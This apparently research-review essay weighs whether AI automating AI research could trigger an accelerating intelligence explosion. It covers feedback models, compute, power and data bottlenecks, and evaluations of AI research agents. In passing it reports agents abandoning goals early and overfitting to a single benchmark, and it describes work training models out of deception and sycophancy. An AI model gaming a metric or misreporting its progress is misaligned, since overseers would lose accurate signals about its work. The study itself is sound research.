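Forethought relies on estimates by Epoch AI, which have a median of 1.4 for computer vision (0.8 to 2.4 from the 5th to the 95th percentile). The central estimate for computer chess is 0.8. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. It calculates that if returns stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

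That speed depends on more than r. The calculation uses

dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1−β)

where E is research labour, λ describes the returns to having more of it, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so r = λ/β and the feedback strength is 1 + λ − β. The paper averages earlier estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Most economists would expect less than a doubling because researchers duplicate each other's work. If both numbers were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but reaching a tenfold pace would take about 32 months instead of 17.

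If r stays constant, neither value makes progress alternate between bursts and stalls. If r fell as researchers used up the available ideas, there would be one burst followed by a long slowdown. Progress could speed up again if a new method made easy improvements available.

Burtsev's model allows repeated bursts and stalls. Within a given research approach, progress gets harder as capability x nears a limit X, and the ratio of feedback to hardening is proportional to X − x. In one of his scenarios, where the limit is 1, the ratio starts at 0.75, rises to about 1.06 as more of AI's work passes testing and enters the next model, and falls back to about 0.75 halfway to the limit. A breakthrough that then raised the limit to 1.5 would double the remaining room and raise the ratio to about 1.5. Burtsev expects a succession of such breakthroughs to produce separate episodes of self-amplifying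 growth. Of the mechanisms considered here, this comes closest to producing this pattern, but he chose the parameters for illustration, and the equation does not determine when breakthroughs arrive.

Chance alone could make large ideas arrive in bursts and stalls, without any feedback from AI improving AI. If large ideas came at random, once every two years on average, 37% of two-year periods would bring none and 26% would bring two or more.

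Automated research would smooth out progress if it found large ideas ten times as often. An average two-year period would then have ten, give or take about three, and a period with none would be extremely rare. But Cunningham and colleagues think AI agents may stay worse at major breakthroughs than at improvements that benchmarks can measure. If so, agents would use up the small improvements soon after each breakthrough, making bursts shorter and sharper, and progress would then stall until the next breakthrough.

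Some ideas improve AI much more than others. Forethought cites an analysis in which single improvements made after pretraining often raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally about as much as a hundredfold increase would. These gains were in particular domains, so overall capability may not rise as much.

### Doing tasks more cheaply and doing new ones

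AI can help research more by doing its existing tasks with less computing power, or by learning tasks that only people could do before. Tadepalli (2026) finds in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a self-sustaining acceleration needs fast enough progress in both.

If AI only gets cheaper to run, the tasks that people still do hold research back. If it only learns new tasks, developers have to spread the same computing power over more of them, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli gives each kind of progress a returns parameter:

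r_E = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort

r_C = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth in research effort]

Both must exceed one, and the smaller determines the long-run outcome. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Efficiency here means research output per unit of computing power when the AI is running, unlike the training efficiency in the models above. It also includes doing the same task better.

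Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to infer what share of them only people can do. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and he estimates the spread of task lengths from METR's tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could still do.

With Tadepalli's preferred inputs, r_E is 1.07 and r_C is 3.45. When he varied the inputs at random within ranges based on published estimates, both parameters exceeded one in 49% of the 200,000 draws, and r_E was the smaller of the two in 80%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

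The value of r_C is high largely because the model measures a task's difficulty by its length. With his other inputs unchanged, r_C would be about 1.35 even if research needed its tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), because the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking. But that share would stop shrinking if AI remained unable to do some tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, such as the judgement they require. The model also leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments.

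In Tadepalli's model, research might first speed up as AI learns new tasks quickly, then slow when the supply of AI labour becomes the constraint. With constant elasticities, however, the faster of these two kinds of progress keeps pulling ahead, so the slower one remains the limit. For the limit to alternate repeatedly, each kind would need to surge at different times. For instance, a new training method might greatly extend the range of tasks AI can do but make it expensive to run, and developers might then spend a year making it cheaper. This is plausible, but Tadepalli estimates average growth rates and does not test it.

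### Cycles in economic growth

Some economic models produce endless cycles without chance events or outside shocks. Kiminori Matsuyama's *Growing Through Cycles* (1999) describes an economy that grows both by accumulating capital and by inventing new products. A firm that invents a product has a monopoly on it for one period, after which competitors copy it and the price falls.

A wave of invention therefore leaves behind many cheap products, and developing more is no longer profitable. Firms instead invest in capital to make the existing products, which enlarges the market until invention becomes profitable again. For some parameter values, steady growth is unstable and the economy alternates between the two phases forever. It grows faster on average than it would on the steady path, so slow phases need not lower long-run growth.

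Parts of this resemble AI development. Progress depends on accumulated chips and new methods, and a developer's lead is temporary if competitors can catch up. Companies might also find it worthwhile to scale up known methods for a while, then look for new ones once scaling becomes less rewarding.

The reason invention stops in Matsuyama's model fits AI less well. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies pay for their work largely with outside investment, which depends on what investors expect. A company may therefore keep looking for new methods even when competitors have made its current model unprofitable. Unlike AI, the inventions in Matsuyama's model also do not help make further inventions.

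Even if the search for new methods came in waves, capability might not. In his model, output grows faster in the phase without invention because firms are accumulating capital. Larger training runs could similarly keep capability rising while algorithmic progress stalls. The model's most useful lesson for AI is that success in one period can make further innovation less attractive in the next.

### Is the feedback strong enough today?

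Cunningham and colleagues use rough data to estimate whether AI research has reached self-sustaining acceleration. They rearrange the condition into three factors, whose product must exceed one:

return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from efficiency

The first factor is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so this factor is 1. For the last factor, they estimate that 2.7 times as much training compute raises the ECI by about 6.5 points, and assume that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency does the same. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points would have to make research effort 2.7 times as large, which is about 15% more research productivity per ECI point.

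They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If Anthropic's researchers have since become four times as productive, as they reported, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. The product of the three factors is then 0.56.

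The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes work with Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The other estimates for Anthropic suggest a productivity gain of 1.5 to 2.5 times, which would give only about 3% to 6% per point. Even that may overstate the effect, because research effort includes computing power as well as people's work.

But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold, for the whole of training. At tenfold, with research effort still tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. At 2.5-fold, an estimate for pretraining at the largest scale, it would rise to about 18%. The threshold would also be higher if research effort has been more than tripling. There are signs of this at OpenAI,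 which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have contributed 17%, which is above the threshold. Testing this would require measuring productivity before and after each new model.

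The calculation omits the loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power. Including this loop would strengthen the feedback, though it would probably act more slowly than the loop through research. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help as much as more training compute, which may be wrong if some algorithms only work in larger training runs.

The result is compatible with Forethought's estimates of r above one, which describe what would happen after AI had taken over all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback while people still do much of it. If that feedback is below one, as they estimate, a breakthrough made today would cause a burst that fades unless more researchers, more compute or another breakthrough follows. As AI takes over more tasks, the same breakthrough could make growth accelerate until it reaches the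 next bottleneck.

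## Could compute, power, time or data run short?

The feedback loop between AI research and better AI can weaken if an input runs short. Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles that could slow progress beyond human-level AI, along with what might counter each one.

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data runs out or grows too slowly | Generated data, simulations, learning by trial and error, methods that need less data |
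| Money and resources | Investment, chips, energy and building sites can't keep up with demand | Revenue from AI, more efficient AI, large construction programmes |
| Limits of neural networks | Today's approach cannot reach human-level AI, even with additions | Research into new approaches, with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort, including larger experiments | More capable and cheaper AI researchers |
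| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Many AI systems working together, learning from direct interaction with the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can test superhuman AI quickly and reliably enough | AI that writes tests and helps human judges |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to restrictions | Economic and military competition |

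They don't consider the list complete, and they leave open whether each obstacle would merely slow progress or hold it back for years.

Adding AI researchers could help as research gets harder, but it could also make physical inputs matter more. People need years of training to become researchers. If AI could do their work, a company could have 20 times as many researchers within hours by taking chips away from other uses, or within weeks by installing more. But AI researchers would still have to run experiments, which also need chips. If the company took those chips to run more researchers, it would be less able to test their ideas.

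### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

Experiments already use most of the compute in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, defined broadly as any training that did not directly shape a released model.

If AI made research labour abundant while compute for experiments stayed scarce, progress could continue as long as labour can substitute for compute. Researchers could then choose experiments more carefully and learn more from each. If labour and compute are complements, the extra researchers would mostly wait for results.

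Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute can substitute for labor in AI research. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They then estimated the elasticity of substitution from how much compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, compute per employee would rise about threefold at an elasticity of 0.5, tenfold at 1, and 380-fold at 2.58.

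Their first estimate was 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute are strong substitutes. If that is right, a compute shortage wouldn't necessarily stop AI from speeding up its own development.

But experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, which assumes that researchers need a certain number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models, rather than a certain amount of compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the margin of error includes zero. At zero, researchers and large experiments would be useful only in fixed proportions, so adding researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

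The estimates differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls tenfold but a near-frontier experiment comes to need 100 times as much of it, the experiment costs ten times as much. Companies in the data spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If the relevant price is that of compute, they bought more of something that had become cheap, as one would expect with substitutes. If it is the price of a large experiment, they spent more on something that had become expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

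The data cannot show which version is right. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. An incorrect ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may not have.

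The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between substitutes and complements. Below that threshold, scarce compute limits how much research any number of AI researchers can do. Self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware would then require past discoveries to make later ones so much easier that human researchers could have set it off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

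Anson Ho and Whitfill argued for experiments in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that a company could run, giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, though varying the amount of AI labour would cost less than varying the number of people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

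Doubling may be too small a change for that survey to be useful. If researchers and compute each account for half of the budget, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41% at 1 and by 47% at 2.58. Few managers could estimate output precisely enough to tell these apart. With ten times as many researchers, output would be 1.8, 3.2 or 4.6 times as high, so asking about a tenfold increase would distinguish these elasticities better.

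### Do better algorithms depend on more compute?

Compute may also determine how much a new algorithm improves efficiency. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain by training small models with and without particular innovations.

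Most of the innovations individually improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together made training 7.9 times as efficient, far less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate effects. These gains are too small to explain a factor of 22,000.

Much of the rest seems to come from innovations that help more at larger scales. One is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gap was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017.

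The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data together account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, so some of the progress that looks like a steady flow of new ideas may come from a few old ideas becoming more valuable as compute grows.

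This evidence has large gaps. The biggest model trained in the study had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so the results rest on a long extrapolation. The study reconstructed a 3,360-fold gain, not a 22,000-fold one. It covered only pretraining, and reinforcement learning may depend on scale differently. It also left out improvements in data because the estimates were too uncertain.

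If algorithms do need more compute to be useful, a shortage would cause a deeper stall and a larger burst afterwards. The usual assumption is that capability depends on A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms add nothing once A exceeds T. In the made-up example below, A and T both start at 1 and normally triple every year. A shortage stops T from growing in the first year, and T catches up in the second.

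| | No shortage | Shortage, with algorithms that work at any scale | Shortage, with algorithms that need more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one year | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| After two years | 81 | 81 | 81 |

In the extreme case, new models stop improving for a year even though researchers are finding better algorithms as fast as ever. Anyone tracking only the models' capabilities would think research had failed. When compute catches up, two years of discoveries take effect at once.

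Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason a long shortage might do less damage than this suggests. Developers expected compute to keep growing, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that would help without more of it. If compute stopped growing, they could start looking. Nobody knows whether many such algorithms exist or how long they would take to find.

### Getting more out of the same compute

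A software intelligence explosion would be an acceleration in AI progress that needs no extra hardware. In its report on the subject, Forethought accepts that fixed compute is a serious obstacle but suggests several ways around it.

More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If an algorithm made it possible to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher could run experiments of that size. But efficiency gains don't help if experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve the final training run and the experiments in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

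A more promising option is to learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its compute. If AI became better than people at such predictions, researchers could answer more questions every year with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu model the benefit of this extrapolation but assume that it doesn't grow.

Much of the dispute about experiment compute therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a researcher who compared the transformer with the LSTM at only one small size would have badly underestimated the transformer's value, but one who tested several sizes could have seen its advantage growing.

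AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, watch it constantly and stop it once the answer is clear. They might focus on work that needs less compute, such as better prompts, fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or divide up a task).

Forethought expects these workarounds to cause some slowdown. It also says researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of compute, which they could no longer do if the scale stopped growing. It therefore lowers its estimate of the returns parameter, r, from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, so the new range includes both acceleration and a slowdown.

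### What researchers expect

Forethought's report *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee. This would give a company 900 times as much research labour, while its compute kept growing at the usual rate.

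Most of the five named the time it takes to run experiments as the main limit. One said that experiments were already queueing for compute. The five expected AI progress to become roughly 2 to 20 times as fast, a large gain but far less than 900-fold.

Three of them estimated how long it would take to make both three years' and ten years' worth of ordinary progress. Their answers imply these average speed-ups:

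| | First 3 years' worth of progress | First 10 years' worth of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 1.5× | 2–2.5× |
| Researcher 4 | 10× | 2.5–3.3× |
| Researcher 5 | 3× | 5–10× |

Researcher 4's answers describe a burst followed by a marked slowdown. The first three years' worth of progress would take less than four months, and the next seven years' worth would take about three years. The other two researchers expected progress to keep getting faster. So people who agree that compute is the main limit can still disagree about whether an early burst would last.

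They disagreed just as much about how far AI could stretch the available compute. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at smaller scales ranged from 5% to tenfold. Small experiments would benefit most from abundant AI labour, because writing the code accounts for much of their cost. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements guide training. It helps models like GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

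We can't learn much about the size of the speed-up from only five people, recruited through the interviewers' own contacts. They also answered before companies had reasoning models or today's coding agents. Their descriptions of what was slowing their own work are better evidence than their forecasts.

### Waiting for training to finish

Training takes time even with plenty of chips. According to Forethought, pretraining the most powerful models can occupy large data centres for several months. If each AI can design a successor only somewhat better than itself, and each successor needs months of training, faster thinking will not speed up progress much.

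Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. In Forethought's example, training initially takes two months and better algorithms make it 30 times as efficient. A developer could finish the next run in 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

That choice would lower the model's ECI. If an efficiency gain raises the ECI as much as the same increase in training compute, a 30-fold gain would add about 22 points and a tenfold gain about 15. The developer would give up 7 points to finish 40 days earlier. This may well be worthwhile when progress is fast, because a model that takes two months to train could be out of date by the time it is ready.

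Developers can also improve a finished model through prompts, scaffolding and short rounds of further training. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, but it doesn't rule out all of these alternatives failing.

A stall caused by a training run would usually last no longer than the run, so a matter of months. It would also be fairly predictable, since the developer knows roughly when the run will end.

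### Chips, memory, electricity and money

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. Growth this fast needs more chips, memory, electricity and money every year, and a shortage of each would look different.

**Chips.** A limit on factory output would slow growth gradually. When computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old, ignoring retired chips. If factories then produced the same amount of capacity every year, the total would grow 1.7-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Better chip designs can raise output without new factories, which take years to build. AI might help design both chips and factories, but as Genewein and colleagues note, it cannot speed up physical manufacturing without limit.

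**Memory.** A processor must wait for data from memory or other chips, and this can take up most of its time as models grow and training uses more chips. If a processor spends half its time waiting, doubling its speed makes the whole system only 1.33 times as fast. This too would slow growth gradually, as each additional chip contributed less. Software could bring some relief quickly. One researcher Forethought interviewed expected a twofold speed-up from mixed-precision training, which stores some numbers less exactly to save memory. Faster memory and better connections between chips require new hardware, so they would probably take years.

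**Electricity.** A data centre cannot open without power, and new power stations and grid connections can take years. A power shortage would therefore delay new capacity by whole data centres at a time. Both shortages and local opposition would affect some places more than others. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion. They may build some of these elsewhere, which would delay the capacity rather than eliminate it.

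A shortage of electricity is more likely than a shortage of factories to end in a burst, because chips can pile up unused until there is power to run them. Suppose training compute normally grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together, these add about 15 points a year to the ECI, based on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how compute affects it. Now suppose that all new chips sit unused for a year, then start running at the same time as the next year's chips.

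| Year | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | ECI points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.3× | 3× | 15 |
| No power for new chips | 1× | 3× | 7 |
| Power arrives | 10.9× | 3× | 23 |
| Normal again | 3.3× | 3× | 15 |

Progress halves in one year and runs at one and a half times its normal rate in the next. If algorithms need more compute to be useful, the difference between the two years would be even greater. Factories that spend a year at maximum output leave no stockpile, so growth would recover only as fast as they could expand.

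A stall caused by a power shortage lasts only as long as the shortage, which can be much shorter than the time it takes to build a power station. If a station takes four years to build and a company orders it three years before the electricity runs out, the shortage lasts one year. Faster AI progress could make ordering early harder by giving companies less warning of how much power they will need.

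**Money.** Investment in AI hardware has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate it rises tenfold in two and a half years and a hundredfold in five, so its growth must eventually slow to the pace of the wider economy. The slowdown could be gradual, with better chips and algorithms keeping effective compute growing in the meantime.

Spending could also fall suddenly, because AI companies depend largely on outside investors. If investors lost confidence, companies might cancel orders within months. They would keep the chips they had, so research could continue, but with little growth in compute. Nobody can say how long investors would take to return. But Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If that continued, more companies could pay for their own expansion.

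### Why the limit on human text did not stop progress

People cannot write new text as fast as developers have been expanding their training runs. Gundlach and colleagues describe the current rule for pretraining, which is to increase model size and the amount of data by the same factor. If compute grows fourfold a year, both must double each year, so after five years a developer would need 32 times as much text.

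Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Images, audio and video might last longer, but people cannot produce them fast enough either.

If training text runs short, the simplest response is to have AI write more. But if developers repeatedly train models on their own unfiltered output, the models stop improving and can get worse, because they copy their own mistakes.

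Training on a model's output can give much better results if the developer first improves or selects that output. For example, a model can use a lot of compute to try many answers to a problem and keep the best. The next model, trained on those answers, learns to find them more quickly and can then search for better ones. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself.

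Reinforcement learning also needs less human text, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task. According to Genewein and colleagues, later stages of training, which are often built around generated tasks, have begun in the past year to use as much compute as pretraining, or more.

These methods make up for scarce data by using more compute, and the supply of compute was still growing quickly. Developers had years of warning and were using the methods before high-quality text ran out, so progress did not stall while they looked for alternatives.

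Data could still hold progress back. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of existing text may bring only a one-time gain. New training environments may be easier to keep producing, especially with AI's help, but they work best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

More compute is a poor replacement for data that has to come from the physical world. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that a lack of real-world data severely limits robotics, and that work on protein folding and fusion reactors needs such data to confirm its results. The researcher thought the best use of abundant AI labour would be to build laboratories that give faster physical feedback. These laboratories would take time to build, and experiments in them could still take as long as the chemical reaction or organism under study requires.

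## Which parts of research does AI still do badly?

AI agents can now write research code and run experiments with little help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can handle a whole research project. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their answer.

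Both papers were submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. One was about whether developers can split a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control each by adjusting the model's parameters. The other was about building an alarm to warn users when models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data, become less accurate because new data differ from the examples the models were given.

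Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional GPU credits, and web access. It could also start helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a clearer final draft.

The original authors rejected both papers. They gave the persona paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a conference-style scale from 1 to 6. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

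The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven coauthors who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers also liked the literature reviews, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The trouble began when the agents' first ideas failed.

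### What went wrong after the first ideas failed

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then worked on a paper reporting a negative result.

They rejected these ideas after small tests, mostly on artificial or hand-picked data. Such tests can easily miss a real effect. If a test detects a good idea only 30% of the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failed test will drop 70% of its good ones.

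The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the problems human experts later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have had a helper agent with no memory of the failed approach start over, but they rarely did.

Both agents spent less than half of their budget for running the model. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they were trained on text written by people, who work far more slowly. The agents also forgot instructions over time. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used its paid credit for the best reviewing tool.

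Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, Codex. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. That left nearly 100 hours unused and too little money to test its best candidate properly. Its paper again lacked a novel contribution, but the agent did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

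### How much can two rejected papers tell us?

Two papers are a very small sample. If agents could produce an acceptable paper 30% of the time, two attempts would both fail 49% of the time. The test is therefore decent evidence that agents don't succeed reliably, but it does little to rule out occasional success.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. This probably didn't decide the outcome, since an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper found many of the same faults. The agent software is another possible cause. A bug in OpenClaw, which ran the first two agents, reset one of them 14 times and the other five times, and each reset erased some of the information the agent was using. But the agent with fewer resets made the same kinds of mistakes, and so did the agent that ran on Codex.

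Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. This could have affected which questions they chose and how they read the logs. They recruited coauthors with other views, some of whom attribute the failures more to faulty reasoning, or to sticking with an early conclusion, than to a lack of creativity.

They also did not test the strongest models. Anthropic had deliberately limited the ability of its Fable 5 model to do frontier AI research, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. The weakness may matter less than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody has shown that self-improving AI needs open-ended research of this kind.

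### Would more training fix these failures?

Some of these failures look easy to fix. A computer can check whether an agent kept to the page limit, used its budget and followed its instructions, so developers can reward agents for doing these things in training. Any stall these failures cause should therefore be short.

Knowing when to abandon a project is harder to train. The agent makes that decision early but gets feedback only days later, when somebody judges the result. Running 10,000 practice projects with a $3,000 budget each would cost up to $30 million, which a large AI company could afford. But if an expert needed one working day to grade each paper, grading them all would take one person about 40 years.

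AI reviewers could remove this obstacle. They already recognised that the agents' drafts were bad, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well in this test. Checking whether AI reviewers are reliable would require giving them a mixture of good and bad unpublished papers.

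The evidence is mixed on whether better models and software help. In earlier trial runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. Extended reasoning improved both its reading and its papers, but the main failures remained. Kirgis and colleagues then asked Fable 5 to rewrite the agents' software to prevent those failures. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, a mistake much like the ones it was meant to correct, and the changes didn't solve the underlying problems.

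### Research with a score to improve

Agents do far better when they can measure their progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that Anthropic researchers built to remove ten kinds of unwanted behaviour from AI models, including deception, prejudice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs).

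Five agents, each running on Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and receive a score from three to five benchmarks. It then posted the result on a shared forum and tried again. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

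A rise from 60% to 80% therefore closes half of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark score doesn't improve, so they needed gains on every benchmark.

The best-scoring methods reduced all ten failures on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

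The comparison wasn't fair, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as fair. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the best of many attempts also favors those with lucky scores. If random error in the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods would look about 5 points better than it was.

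The agents succeeded mostly by refining known methods, without needing original ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one approach from the existing literature, and the variety of methods didn't grow as scores improved. Starting from a human researcher's idea made no difference to their results.

People made one important contribution by choosing what to measure. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests.

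Fast feedback also helps, because even a checkable answer isn't enough for rapid progress if each check takes a long time. In six days, one chip could run 288 half-hour tests one after another, while an agent in the shadow evaluation got one expert verdict at the end. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an AI system has been working for days.

The method also worked on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So an AI system can already help improve a stronger one, although this experiment didn't cover failures that nobody knows how to measure.

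### Is AI research as checkable as mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks that most of the important work in AI research is the kind agents do well. He compares it to mathematics, where a computer can often check a proof. He writes that AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems with a million-dollar reward.

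Patel quotes Toby Ord, who objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability. He also thinks the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of proofs may be of little value to them. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method improves its models, and it can find out by trying the method.

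He uses the transformer as an example. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. If so, persistent agents might have found it by trying combinations of those ideas. But this is easier to say with hindsight, and an agent that tried the transformer only at a small scale might have underrated it and moved on.

Cindy Wu, a critic of the essay, objects that somebody has to define a good measure before an agent can improve it, and that this is most of the work. In a reply, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, lists several measures of general progress:

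- how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen;
- how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game;
- how many open problems in mathematics it solves.

He adds that good methods tend to spread. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

Chen and colleagues found that agents that optimised for one benchmark produced improvements that didn't carry over outside it, as Wu would expect. When agents optimised for several different benchmarks, the improvements did carry over, which supports Patel. A set of imperfect measures can apparently be good enough, at least for problems that people already understand fairly well.

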